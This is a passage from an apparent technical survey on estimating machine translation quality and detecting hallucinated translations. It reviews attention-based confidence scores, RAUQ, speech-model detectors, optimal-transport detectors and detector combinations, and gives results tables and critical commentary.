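A τ of 0.123 means that the score agreed with people 56% of the time, and −0.200 means 40%. With at most 200 pairs, a useless score would often have a τ at least 0.07 from zero by chance. The positive values are therefore weak evidence, while −0.200 is harder to attribute to chance.

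Rikters and Fishel give an example of disagreement in which people rated a translation highly but it scored only −3.45. According to the translation, a 28-year-old man who had recently moved to San Francisco had died that week. They attribute the low score to the free wording, which leaves some function words and word pieces without a clear counterpart in the source. Free wording can have this effect, but the translation also omits two details in the reference, that the man was a chef and that he was found dead in the stairwell of a local mall. The attention score may therefore have been more accurate here than Rikters and Fishel thought. The raters saw only two translations at a time, so they may have graded this one highly just because the other was worse.

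The same scores did better at cleaning training data. Rikters and Fishel back-translated millions of news sentences, kept the half with the highest total confidence, and trained new models on it together with the real data. For comparison, they also selected half with a language model that measured how probable each translation was as text. These are the BLEU scores on the full test sets:

| Artificial training pairs | English-Latvian | Latvian-English | English-German | German-English |
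|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.90 | 12.40 | 20.11 | 26.26 |
| All | 13.50 | 13.81 | 22.68 | 29.35 |
| Half, chosen by language model | 13.52 | 14.30 | 23.48 | 29.42 |
| Half, chosen by attention | 12.76 | 14.83 | 23.16 | 29.47 |

The largest reported gain from filtering is 2.22 BLEU, for Latvian-English, but it was measured on 200 development sentences. On the full test set the gain was 1.02 BLEU, and for English-Latvian, filtering by attention lowered the score by 0.74 BLEU.

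A score that barely agrees with people's judgments can still improve a translation system, partly because the two tests involve different comparisons. The volunteers compared two translations of the same sentence, which may both have been mediocre. A filter compares translations of different sentences by the same system, and it helps even if it removes only the worst of them, such as the one about intercultural dialogue.

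The direction of translation may also matter. Filtering helped the Latvian-English model, whose artificial Latvian came from the English-Latvian system, where τ was slightly positive. It harmed the English-Latvian model, whose artificial data came from the Latvian-English system, where τ was negative. This explanation is tentative, because Rikters and Fishel found no clear reason for the difference, and another of their comparisons with the human judgements points the other way, with an overlap of 52% for English-Latvian and 60% for Latvian-English.

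They also used the score to choose between the two systems' translations, which is close to what the volunteers did. For English-Latvian, where the systems were about equally good, this raised BLEU by 0.99 over the better system's score. For the German pairs, where one system was clearly better, BLEU fell by 2.16 and 3.47. Comparing attention scores between models is risky because a poor system's attention can be more sharply focused when producing a bad translation than a good system's is when producing a decent one.

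### Perfect attention, no translation

Attention weights contain no information about which word the model wrote. If the model mistranslates *kapentat* as "candle" with all its attention on *kapentat*, the weights look the same as they would for the correct word.

The extreme case is a sentence copied from the source. *Debugging Neural Machine Translations* (Rikters, 2018) describes a system that should have translated "Kepler measures spin rates of stars in Pleiades cluster" into Latvian but returned the English unchanged. Every output token attended to exactly one source token, so coverage scored 100%, both dispersion scores were about 99%, and total confidence was 95.44%. Attention-based scores can therefore be high for an untranslated sentence, and token probabilities have the same weakness.

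Rikters added a penalty for similarity to the source. If S is the share of text that the longest matching passage covers and L is the length of the translation, the penalty is

OP = (0.8 + 0.01L) × (5S − 2) × (0.7 + S) × tan S

and it applies when S is at least 0.3. For a nine-word sentence, a complete copy costs 7.1 and a half copy only 0.3, which leaves room for names that stay the same in both languages. With the penalty, confidence in the copied sentence fell to 25.02%. The formula looks hand-tuned, and as printed it has a small flaw: between 0.3 and 0.4 the middle factor is negative, so a moderate overlap slightly raises confidence. More importantly, the repair uses the text and not the attention weights, which is a fair sign that the weights alone could not have revealed the problem.

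### Attention for translations from any system

Commercial translation services do not usually reveal their attention weights, and statistical systems have none. In *Low-Resource Translation Quality Estimation for Estonian*, Yankovskaya and Fishel (2018) therefore used forced decoding with a second translation model and computed the penalties from that model's attention.

Their data came from a translation company, whose editors had corrected machine translations of technical texts into Estonian. A translation from German counted as acceptable if it needed at most seven edits, and one from English if it needed at most six. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was trained to predict acceptability from five attention features: the three penalties, their total, and the ratio of input to output dispersion. The table gives the Matthews correlation between predicted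 and actual labels, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Features | German-Estonian | English-Estonian |
|---|---|---|
| Attention of the original model | 0.593 | 0.659 |
| Attention of the second model | 0.598 | 0.556 |
| 17 standard text features | 0.589 | 0.708 |
| Original model's attention and text features | 0.611 | 0.756 |
| Second model's attention and text features | 0.617 | 0.751 |

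Combined with the text features, the second model's attention was as useful as the original's. Without a trained classifier it did worse. The total score had a correlation of −0.668 with the number of edits for German and −0.689 for English when the weights came from the original model, but only −0.467 and −0.412 when they came from the second one. (Negative is right here, because confident translations should need few edits.)

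These correlations are far stronger than any in the Latvian experiment, and sentence length may be one reason. Yankovskaya and Fishel counted edits without dividing by length, because the raw count matched editing time better. Long sentences need more edits, and they also get lower attention scores because their entropies can be higher. Sentence length alone would therefore have correlated with the number of edits too, but the study does not report how strongly.

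### Many heads and many layers

A typical Transformer decoder has six layers with eight heads each, so every translation comes with 48 attention matrices instead of one. Averaging them before computing entropy can destroy the signal. If one head puts all its weight on *Kassid* and another puts all its weight on *söövad*, each has an entropy of zero, but their average has an entropy of 0.69. Rikters saw this in a 15-layer convolutional model, where the combined weights seemed to connect every source token with every output token.

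Fomicheva and colleagues therefore computed the output dispersion of each head separately and took either the average or the minimum. They also looked for the single head whose entropy correlated best with human ratings. These are the correlations on their 2020 data set, with the signs reversed so that higher is better:

| Language pair | Log-probability | Average entropy | Minimum entropy | Best single head |
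|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian-English | 0.647 | 0.382 | 0.524 | 0.636 |
| Estonian-English | 0.486 | 0.377 | 0.329 | 0.416 |
| Nepali-English | 0.482 | 0.205 | 0.265 | 0.381 |
| Sinhala-English | 0.399 | 0.10 | 0.097 | 0.255 |
| English-Chinese | 0.257 | 0.112 | 0.067 | 0.168 |
| English-German | 0.208 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.241 |

The average and the minimum did worse than plain log-probability on every pair, often by a wide margin. The best head did much better and beat log-probability on English-German, but finding it requires rated translations. Using the same ratings to choose the best of many heads and to test it also inflates the result. With 1,000 sentences, though, the best of 48 heads unrelated to quality would reach a correlation of only about 0.07 by chance, so most of the improvement must be real.

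Fomicheva and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results. First, words in different languages don't correspond one to one, so spread-out attention doesn't necessarily indicate a bad translation. Second, earlier research had found that attention heads have different functions, and a simple average mixes the informative heads with the rest.

If rated translations are available, a model can learn from all the attention heads instead of relying on one. Yankovskaya and Fishel (2021), in *Direct Exploitation of Attention Weights for Translation Quality Estimation*, compared two ways to do this. One gave the 48 entropies to an ensemble of decision trees. The other gave the complete attention matrices to a convolutional network, a type used to recognise patterns in images. A matrix holds information that its entropies lack. For example, if every output word attends almost entirely to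 the same source word, the output dispersion is as low as in a perfect translation, but the matrix has a visible stripe.

| Method | Training labels | Estonian-English | English-German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 entropies | 8,000 human ratings | 0.517 | 0.395 |
| Whole matrices | 8,000 human ratings | 0.518 | 0.22 |
| Whole matrices | 300,000 automatic scores | 0.577 | 0.383 |
| Whole matrices | Both | 0.599 | 0.381 |

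These are correlations with human ratings on the 2020 competition's test set. The automatic scores came from BLEURT, which compares a translation with a reference, so the third method needs reference translations but no new ratings. When trained on human ratings alone, the network had too little data for English-German, and the simpler entropies did much better.

Training clearly helps, but the results are less impressive beside other scores from the same period. In the 2020 experiments by Fomicheva and colleagues, the mean log-probability under dropout reached 0.642 on Estonian-English without any labels, though the test sentences may have differed. It reached 0.259 on English-German, so the attention models may have done better there.

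Yankovskaya and Fishel also trained networks to predict the amount of post-editing from only half the layers. For English-German, the last three decoder layers gave a correlation of 0.43, the same as all six, while the first three gave only 0.136. For Estonian-English, the first three still reached 0.490, compared with 0.580 for all six.

### Attention in language models

One of the best-known attention scores for decoder-only language models, which have no cross-attention, is RAUQ (recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification). It measures how strongly each output token attends to the token just before it, and does not use the source. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) noticed that in a few heads this weight is normally high but drops when the model writes something false. For example,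 when asked what King Henry holds in a portrait, Llama 3.1 8B answered with a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger, and in one head of layer 29, attention to the preceding token fell sharply at "falcon".

The calculation has four steps:

1. In each layer, pick the head with the highest average attention from each output token to the one before it.
2. Give the first token a confidence c₁ equal to its probability p₁. For every later token, compute cᵢ = αpᵢ + (1 − α)aᵢcᵢ₋₁, where aᵢ is the chosen head's attention to the preceding token.
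3. Average −ln cᵢ over the output to get the layer's uncertainty.
4. Take the highest uncertainty among the middle third of the layers.

Suppose three tokens each have a probability of 0.9 and α is 0.2, the value used for models without instruction tuning. If both attention weights are 0.8, the confidences are 0.90, 0.76 and 0.66, and the uncertainty is 0.26. If the last weight drops to 0.2, the last confidence falls to 0.30 and the uncertainty doubles to 0.53. The log-probabilities are the same in both cases. The formula includes the previous token's confidence, so a low-confidence token also lowers confidence in the tokens that build on it.

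Step 1 needs no rated data, a requirement that limited the use of the best single head in translation models. When Vazhentsev and colleagues chose heads on a small validation set instead, the average result was about the same. RAUQ adds less than 1% to the running time, whereas the sampling methods they tested added more than 400%.

On two translation test sets, with quality measured by the learned metric COMET, RAUQ had prediction rejection ratios of 39% and 51% for Llama 3.1 8B. The ratio covers only the most uncertain half of the outputs. An earlier score that uses only attention weights reached 18% on both sets. Excluding its attention to the prompt, which contains the source sentence, raised this to 20%, and also selecting heads as RAUQ does hardly changed the result. Attention therefore seems of little use in translation unless it is combined with the token probabilities.

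Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, replaced the weight aᵢ with the average attention to all input tokens, reasoning that a model that attends little to a supplied passage is more likely to contradict it. They tested this on questions about self-contradictory passages, which the model should decline to answer. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the area under the ROC curve was 0.722, compared with 0.709 for ordinary RAUQ, 0.504 for the length-normalised log-probability and 0.469 for semantic entropy. On questions that tested the models' own knowledge, semantic entropy did best.

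Attention to the input probably does not explain the 0.722. A head's weights add up to one, so their average over a 200-token passage is at most 0.005, and the attention term almost vanishes from the formula. This leaves roughly αpᵢ for every token except the first, whose probability RAUQ does not multiply by α. With α at 0.2, this factor adds about 1.4 to the uncertainty of a ten-token answer but nothing to that of a one-token answer. The score may therefore largely measure answer length. Hajji and colleagues also chose α to give the best results on the same benchmarks.

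### Hallucinations in speech models

In speech, attention to the input does appear to carry a usable signal. A correct transcript follows the recording from beginning to end, so the attention weights in some heads form a clear diagonal. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) shows that this diagonal can collapse when the model invents text, with attention returning to the start of the audio.

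They computed four features for every head of two speech language models, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B:

- the share of attention that goes to the audio rather than to the text written so far
- the correlation between the audio weights of consecutive output tokens, which rises if attention gets stuck
- the entropy of the weights over the audio
- the entropy of the weights over the text input

A logistic regression model, which gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability, was then trained to detect hallucinations. The 40,000 training examples for speech recognition were labelled automatically, based on word errors and differences in meaning from the correct transcript. In a comparison with 1,950 outputs that people had checked, 98% of the outputs labelled as hallucinations were hallucinations, but the labels missed more than half of all hallucinations.

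The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. For translation, the 5% of outputs with the lowest XCOMET scores counted as hallucinations, so random scoring would give an area of about 0.05.

| Test | Model | Average token entropy | RAUQ | Attention classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing parliamentary speech | Qwen-2-Audio | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Transcribing parliamentary speech | Voxtral-3B | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
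| Transcribing telephone calls | Qwen-2-Audio | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Transcribing telephone calls | Voxtral-3B | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Translating speech | Qwen-2-Audio | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Translating speech | Voxtral-3B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.43 |

The classifier was clearly better on parliamentary speech, which it was trained on. On telephone calls, token entropy beat it for both models. For Qwen-2-Audio, the classifier flagged 76% of the calls as hallucinations when about 21% were. Its ranking was still reasonable, so much of the problem was that the threshold no longer fitted. A smaller version for Voxtral-3B with 99 features reached 0.64 on the calls, better than the full classifier or entropy, probably because a classifier with thousands of features overfits easily.

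Waldendorf and colleagues had to train new classifiers for translation, because the ones trained on transcription reached only 0.15 and 0.08 on that task. Of the 50 most informative heads for each feature, between 8 and 32% were the same for both tasks. Anyone using this method would therefore need labelled examples for each task and, apparently, for each model.

### Does attention show what the model used?

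All the hand-designed penalties assume that the weights reveal which source words produced an output word. Critics have disputed this since the early days of neural translation. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) collects several of their criticisms, including Koehn and Knowles's warning that attention can diverge dramatically from word alignment. According to *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017), the divergence arises because attention also covers context words that influence the translation. Attention to these words may well be useful to the model, but the penalties treat it as absentmindedness.

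Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested the assumption by changing the weights. In one example, a recurrent German-English model produced "accessible" while attending mainly to *verfügbar*, which has the same meaning. When they removed all attention from *verfügbar* and moved most of it to *alle* ("everyone"), the model still produced "accessible". For every output word, they tried shuffling the weights, making them equal, and removing the largest one. At least one of these changes left the word unchanged for 68% of function words and 21% of content words.

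They conclude that attention cannot reliably explain a model's decisions, but the same results are more encouraging for its use as a confidence score. Four out of five content words, on which the meaning mostly depends, changed under all three alterations. When the model kept only the most strongly weighted source position, 83% of content words stayed the same. Function words depend less on the source, so their attention weights provide little information. The end-of-sentence marker was the clearest case, with 94% of its occurrences unaffected. A penalty that averages over all tokens therefore includes a lot of this noise.

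For Transformers, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, defend attention as an explanation while confirming that it aligns words badly. Models systematically place much of their attention on uninformative source tokens. They do so, the paper argues, to regulate how much a prediction depends on the source and how much on the translation so far. Attention would then be informative, but not in the way the coverage penalty assumes, since an uninformative token could have a total far above 1 in a perfectly good translation. (Heavy attention to the end-of-sentence token has become a hallucination test in its own right.)

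Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, measured how well cross-attention reflects the relevance of each part of the input in encoder-decoder speech models. To measure relevance directly, they blanked out random parts of each recording 20,000 times and recorded how much the predictions changed. For the larger models, the correlation between this measure and cross-attention, averaged over heads and layers, was between 0.49 and 0.63. They describe this as capturing about half of the input's relevance, though it explains only 24 to 40% of the variance. Individual heads did worse than averages here, whereas in the 2020 translation tests they predicted quality better than averages did. Both results can hold because a head's attention can signal poor output without accurately showing which parts of the input mattered.

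The objection therefore applies most strongly to Rikters and Fishel's penalties, which depend on a particular interpretation of the weights. A trained classifier needs only a consistent difference between good and bad outputs, whatever causes it. RAUQ does not seem to depend specifically on attention either. When Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced its attention weights with scores from integrated gradients, a method that traces a prediction back through the network, the average prediction rejection ratio fell by only 0.4%.

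## Detecting translations detached from their source

A hallucination is a translation whose content is detached from the source sentence. It may be perfectly fluent, so a reader who doesn't know the source language has no reason to doubt it. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, distinguish three kinds, with these examples from a German-English model:

| Kind | What the German means | What the model wrote |
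|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory (repetitive) | When the rules make compromise impossible, one speaks of aporia | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia" |
| Strongly detached | Bus and underground tickets cost too much, above all in Stockholm | "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm", and near the station |
| Fully detached | Move into the rooms, open the windows on to the view, breathe deeply, marvel | "The staff were very friendly and helpful" |

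The strongly detached translation at least keeps Stockholm. The fully detached one keeps nothing.

Omissions do not count as hallucinations here, because the part the model did translate may be faithful. A mistranslated name does not count either, because it is a failed attempt to translate something in the source. In the Estonian sentence about Lake Tanganyika, "Tanzeri" is a garbled name, while "silver thread" seems to correspond to nothing in the source.

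The boundary between hallucinations and other translation errors can be hard to draw. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) counts a wrong word as a hallucination only if no source word belongs to the same category of meaning, is semantically connected to it, or could plausibly have led to it. In one example, an English sentence describes a player's two goals and two assists in Washington's win over the Atlanta Thrashers. The Chinese translation says he won two awards at a match in Atlanta, but did not receive any award. The annotators marked the missing goals, assists and score as omissions, and only the final clause as a hallucination.

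Guerreiro, Voita and Martins had two professional translators label the same 400 translations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.89 for full detachment and 0.86 for repetition, but only 0.45 for strong detachment and 0.42 for mistranslated names.

### Searching 1.3 million translations

Earlier studies had reported hallucinations in 0.2 to 2% of translations. To get enough examples, researchers often induced them, for instance by adding noise to the source sentences or the training data. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins wanted hallucinations that occurred naturally, so they trained a Transformer with 77 million parameters on two thirds of 5.8 million German-English sentence pairs and translated the remaining third. They then filtered out badly matched pairs, which left about 1.3 million.

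They then scored the translations with many detectors, including these:

- **Log-probability** is the length-normalised score from a single pass.
- **Dropout dissimilarity** compares the ordinary translation with ten translations generated with dropout on, using Meteor.
- **End-of-sentence attention** is the share of all attention that falls on the source's end-of-sentence token.
- **Ignored source** is the share of source words whose total attention, added up over the whole output, is below 0.2.
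- **COMET** and **COMET-QE** are learned quality metrics. COMET uses a reference translation and COMET-QE doesn't.

The attention weights are averages over the heads of the last decoder layer. Suppose a source has six words and an end-of-sentence token, and the output has six tokens. If each output token puts 90% of its attention on the end-of-sentence token and spreads the rest evenly over the words, the end-of-sentence token receives a total attention of 5.4 and each word receives 0.1. End-of-sentence attention is then 90%, and six of the seven source tokens count as ignored. If the model instead translates only the first three words and attends only to the word it is translating, end-of-sentence attention is zero but four of the seven source tokens are ignored. The ignored-source test therefore also detects omissions, and it was the best detector for them.

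For each detector, the team took the 250 translations with the worst scores and another 250 from roughly the worst 5,000 (0.4%). Professional translators labelled the resulting 3,415 translations. They found 2,048 that were correct, 1,073 with less severe errors and 294 hallucinations. Of the hallucinations, 118 were fully detached, 90 were strongly detached and 86 were oscillatory.

### Why log-probability did best

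Log-probability found the most hallucinations among the detectors that need no reference, and did about as well as COMET with a reference. Dale, Voita and colleagues (*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, 2022) later measured the area under the ROC curve on the same translations and also included the character-based metric chrF.

| Score | All hallucinations | Fully detached |
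|---|---|---|
| COMET, with reference | 83.4% | 87.7% |
| Log-probability | 83.0% | 93.5% |
| chrF, with reference | 75.4% | 89.6% |
| COMET-QE, no reference | 70.2% | 66.1% |

Almost all the translations flagged by end-of-sentence attention were correct. This fits Ferrando and Costa-jussà's finding that models routinely attend to uninformative tokens. The ignored-source test did much better, second only to log-probability among the reference-free methods. But log-probability also flagged most of the hallucinations that the test found, so Guerreiro, Voita and Martins recommend using log-probability instead.

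COMET-QE had been one of the best reference-free metrics for ordinary translation quality. Most of the translations it flagged were wrong, but few were hallucinations. It did well only on oscillatory hallucinations and missed nearly all the fully detached ones. The likely reason is that its training data contained few really bad translations. Keeping only the translations that both COMET-QE and log-probability flagged would have lost nearly 80% of the hallucinations that log-probability found.

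Simple rules varied in precision. One rule flags a translation of very low estimated quality if its most repeated four-word sequence occurs at least two more times than any four-word sequence in the source. It caught 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations with no false alarms. Another rule flags identical translations of different sources. It flagged 10 hallucinations, 19 other errors and 18 correct translations.

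Because detectors were used to choose the examples, annotators never saw hallucinations that no detector flagged. The results therefore can't show how many of the 1.3 million translations were hallucinations or what share of them any detector found. Comparisons with newer detectors are also skewed. The data include the original detectors' worst false alarms but not those of a newer detector, which makes the newer one look better, but they also leave out hallucinations that only the newer one would have found, which makes it look worse.

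The share of hallucinations is also far higher than in ordinary use. Suppose one translation in 1,000 is a hallucination, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. In 100,000 translations it would find 90 hallucinations and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

### Replacing a flagged translation

False alarms matter less if the system can deal with flagged translations automatically. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins took 200 translations flagged using log-probability, generated ten alternatives for each with dropout on, and kept the alternative with the best COMET-QE score. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the share of hallucinations fell by about two thirds. Nearly all the translations that were already correct stayed correct.

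In one case, the original sentence said that mobile phones can do everything except laundry and vacuuming, but the model translated it as "The staff were very friendly and helpful". The replacement translation said that phones can do everything "except on laundry and dustproofing", which is clumsy but recognisable.

COMET-QE was better than log-probability at choosing replacements, although it was much worse at finding hallucinations. Choosing a replacement is a different task because it only requires identifying a good translation among ten candidates, and most of the hallucinations had at least one good alternative. The model could evidently translate those sentences and had produced a hallucination the first time by chance.

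Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair. The 118 cases contained only 44 different sentences. Four were exact copies of reference translations in the training data, and others contained long passages that occurred there often. These errors may therefore be more deeply rooted in what the model learned.

Dale and colleagues repeated the experiment on a harder sample of 200 sentences, for which 55% of the original translations were hallucinations and only 20% were correct. Selecting among alternative translations with COMET-QE raised the share of correct translations to 54%. Selecting with LaBSE, a model that measures how similar two sentences in different languages are, raised it to 56%. In automatic tests, dropout produced better alternatives than sampling or diverse beam search, and quality was still rising beyond ten alternatives.

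### How abnormal is the attention?

The two attention tests detect particular patterns, whereas Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, measure how far a translation's attention is from normal. They average the attention over all output tokens, which leaves one weight πⱼ for each of the n source tokens. Optimal transport then gives the least work needed to turn one set of weights into another, as if they were piles of earth.

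Their simpler score compares the weights with perfectly even ones and charges the same for every move, whatever the distance:

distance to uniform = ½ Σⱼ |πⱼ − 1/n|

If four source tokens have weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the differences from 0.25 are 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the distance is 0.6. Equal weights have a distance of zero.

The other score compares the weights with those of up to 1,000 good translations of about the same length, and here the distance also depends on how far weight has to move. Moving 0.6 to the next position adds 0.6 to the distance, and moving it three positions adds 1.8. The score is the average of the four smallest distances. A combined detector uses the distance to uniform when it is higher than for 99.9% of the good translations, and the distance to good translations otherwise.

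These are the areas under the ROC curve on the 3,415 translations. Source contribution, explained below, and the two external models at the bottom are there for comparison. CometKiwi is the successor to COMET-QE.

| Detector | All | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored source | 79.4% | 95.8% | 77.4% | 59.5% |
| Log-probability | 83.4% | 95.6% | 80.2% | 71.1% |
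| Distance to uniform | 80.4% | 96.4% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| Distance to good translations | 84.2% | 88.2% | 77.6% | 87.8% |
| Combined distances | 87.2% | 96.6% | 78.9% | 85.7% |
| Source contribution | 84.3% | 98.2% | 73.8% | 71.4% |
| CometKiwi | 87.0% | 87.8% | 81.8% | 93.0% |
| LaBSE | 91.7% | 98.9% | 89.7% | 84.6% |

(Dale and colleagues count 323 hallucinations in the same data instead of 294, which probably explains why their figures for log-probability are slightly different.)

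The combined distances improve on log-probability almost entirely by better detecting oscillatory translations. Some of that gain comes from length rather than attention itself. A repetitive output is too long for its source, so good translations of the same length have longer sources, and their attention is distributed differently. When the team compared with good translations of any length, the area for that score fell from 84.2% to 80.7%.

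All these detectors would be less useful to an editor than their areas under the curve suggest. When log-probability is set to catch 90% of the hallucinations, or about 265, it also wrongly flags 59% of the other translations, or about 1,840. At the same detection rate, the combined distances wrongly flag 48% and LaBSE 27%.

Guerreiro and colleagues report 54% for CometKiwi on this measure and conclude that their detector beats it, but the 54% looks like a mistake. Their own results for the three types are 34%, 43% and 24%. A threshold loose enough to catch 90% of the hardest type would catch at least 90% of all three combined, so the overall rate should be at most about 43%. *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (Himmi, Staerman and colleagues, 2024) reports 35% for the same metric and data. If that figure is right, CometKiwi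 raises fewer false alarms than the attention detector.

Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, examined all six decoder layers of the same model. They measured the attention's distance to uniform at each output token, then averaged the distances. For fully detached hallucinations, the area under the curve was 58% in the first layer, above 93% in the next four and 75% in the last. The last layer had worked well for Guerreiro and colleagues, probably because they averaged the attention before measuring its distance to uniform. In a good translation, the last layer often focuses sharply on one source token at a time, which looks abnormal at a single step but evens out over the sentence.

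In a fully detached hallucination, the model's attention hardly moves across the source. Onyshchuk and colleagues recorded which source token received the most attention at each step and computed the entropy of these choices. If ten output tokens all attend most to the same source token, the entropy is 0. If they attend most to ten different ones, it is 2.30. The score reached 95.7% on fully detached hallucinations but only 50.8%, or chance, on repetitive ones. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) had reported a similar pattern in hallucinations provoked by altering the source, where the model relied on a few source tokens, especially early ones.

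The method did not transfer well to summarisation. Attention distances distinguished faithful from unfaithful news summaries with a balanced accuracy of 57%, compared with 50% for guessing and 72% for a trained fact-checking model. Even the 57% is optimistic, because the threshold was fitted to the test data. Onyshchuk and colleagues suggest that a summariser can attend to the right passage and still misreport it, in which case the attention looks normal.

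### How much the source contributed

Attention shows which source tokens the decoder attends to, but each prediction also depends on the output tokens already generated. Dale and colleagues therefore used ALTI+ to measure how much of each prediction comes from the source. ALTI+ expresses the output of every Transformer layer as a sum of contributions from individual input tokens and tracks these contributions through the network. The score is the source tokens' total share of each prediction, averaged over the output tokens. For a two-token output with source shares of 60% and 20%, the score is 40%.

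With the threshold set to catch 90% of fully detached hallucinations, 67% of the flagged translations were fully detached, compared with 31% for log-probability. For hallucinations of all kinds, the figures were 12.5% and 13.9%. Averaging over the output probably removed the advantage, because the faithful half of a translation can hide the invented half.

LaBSE did better still, at 70% for fully detached translations and 26% overall. Its training resembles this task, since it learns to pick the true translation of a sentence from several candidates. Researchers have since used such similarity models in place of quality metrics. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), for instance, checks for hallucinations by comparing outputs with reference translations using a similarity model rather than COMET.

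### Beyond German and English

All these results come from one small model and one language pair. The HalOmi data cover 18 translation directions, including some with Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, and contain translations from a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB, a multilingual translation model. Dale and colleagues found that most conclusions from German-English did not hold on these data. Log-probability was the most stable detector across the directions, while the attention distances performed close to chance.

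On the ten directions between English and Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian or Spanish, Himmi and colleagues report areas of 86.7% for log-probability, 82.3% for source contribution and 64.8% for the combined distances. The distances may have dropped partly because the HalOmi team stopped the model from repeating any four-token sequence, which removes many of the oscillatory hallucinations that the distances detected best. That can't explain the whole drop, and the HalOmi team also argues that attention is an unreliable guide to what the model used.

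LaBSE reached 88.8% on those ten directions, but external models often failed on low-resource languages because their training data contained too little text in them. The exception was BLASER-QE, a quality estimator built on sentence representations for very many languages. Where no such model exists, the translation model's own signals are the safer choice.

HalOmi also made it possible to test for omissions separately. The best detector reversed the source-contribution score to measure how much each source token contributed to the output, since an unused token has probably gone untranslated. *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hallucinations from omissions without access to the translation model. It aligns the words of the source and the translation by similarity and adds an artificial "null" word to each side. A translated word that aligns with null suggests a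 hallucination, and a source word that does so suggests an omission.

### Combining detectors

Because the detectors miss different hallucinations, Himmi and colleagues added the detectors' scores together. They first rescaled each score using its lowest and highest values on a reference set, so that a log-probability and a similarity became comparable. The method needs no labelled examples, and about 1,000 unlabelled translations were enough for the reference set.

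On the German-English data, combining all six detectors raised the area from 91.7% for LaBSE alone to 94.1% and cut the false alarms at 90% detection from 27% to 17%. Combining only the three detectors that rely solely on the translation model gave an area of 89.1%, compared with 87.0% for the best of the three. On HalOmi, the combination of all detectors also had the highest area (91.2%), but its false-alarm rate of 28.85% was practically the same as the 28.86% of plain log-probability.

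In *Fact over Fiction* (October 2026), Obeysekara and Jayatilleke trained a detector for Sinhala-English translation on artificial errors made by swapping names, changing numbers, inserting antonyms and having a model rewrite the English. On held-out examples of the same kind, the detector had an area under the curve of 97.2%, compared with 88.2% for LaBSE and 88.0% for log-probability. When they tuned a weighted combination, the best weight for log-probability was zero.

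This comparison favours the trained detector. Many of the artificial errors, such as a wrong number, would not count as hallucinations under the definitions above. The log-probabilities came from forced decoding with an NLLB model. That model had produced many of the errors itself, but by rewriting English sentences rather than translating Sinhala ones, so the log-probabilities don't show how confident a model is when it hallucinates in translation. The detector does use the source, as its performance fell to chance when it was given the wrong Sinhala sentences. But a version trained on the English alone still reached 85%, so the artificial errors leave traces in the English text. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins had tested an older detector trained on artificial errors, and most of the natural translations it flagged were correct.

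Obeysekara and Jayatilleke also ran their detector on 1,485 sentences translated by each of eight real systems. It flagged between 51 and 433 translations per system, but nobody has checked how many of these are hallucinations. For the strongest systems, the detector's scores were almost unrelated to log-probability. Either those systems hallucinate confidently, or the detector mostly flags good translations. The second possibility is serious because some of the detector's training examples label harmless synonyms, such as "said" for "stated", as errors.

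Detectors now also supply training data for large language models that translate. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) describes training such models to prefer sound translations over hallucinated ones, which cut the hallucination rate by 96% on average, and by 89% in three languages not used in training. Natural hallucinations are so rare that collecting them requires translating a huge amount of text and using a detector to find them. The models can therefore learn to avoid only the kinds of hallucination the detector can find.

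## Finding the wrong words inside an output

Most flawed translations are largely correct sentences with one or two wrong words, rather than hallucinations, and an editor would like to know which words are wrong. Marking them is much harder than scoring the whole sentence, even though the model already computes a probability for every token. A sentence score averages over many tokens, which cancels some of the noise, while a word score uses only the one or two tokens in that word.

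### Reordering, omissions and knock-on effects

Labels for single words often come from post-editing. A program aligns the translation with an editor's corrected version and labels every word it can't match as wrong. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement*, give the example of a Chinese translation meaning "I am very happy to be asked to speak here". The editor moved the words about being happy to the end of the sentence and changed "asked" to "invited". The program therefore labelled "I", "very", "happy" and "asked" as errors, although human judges accepted all of them.

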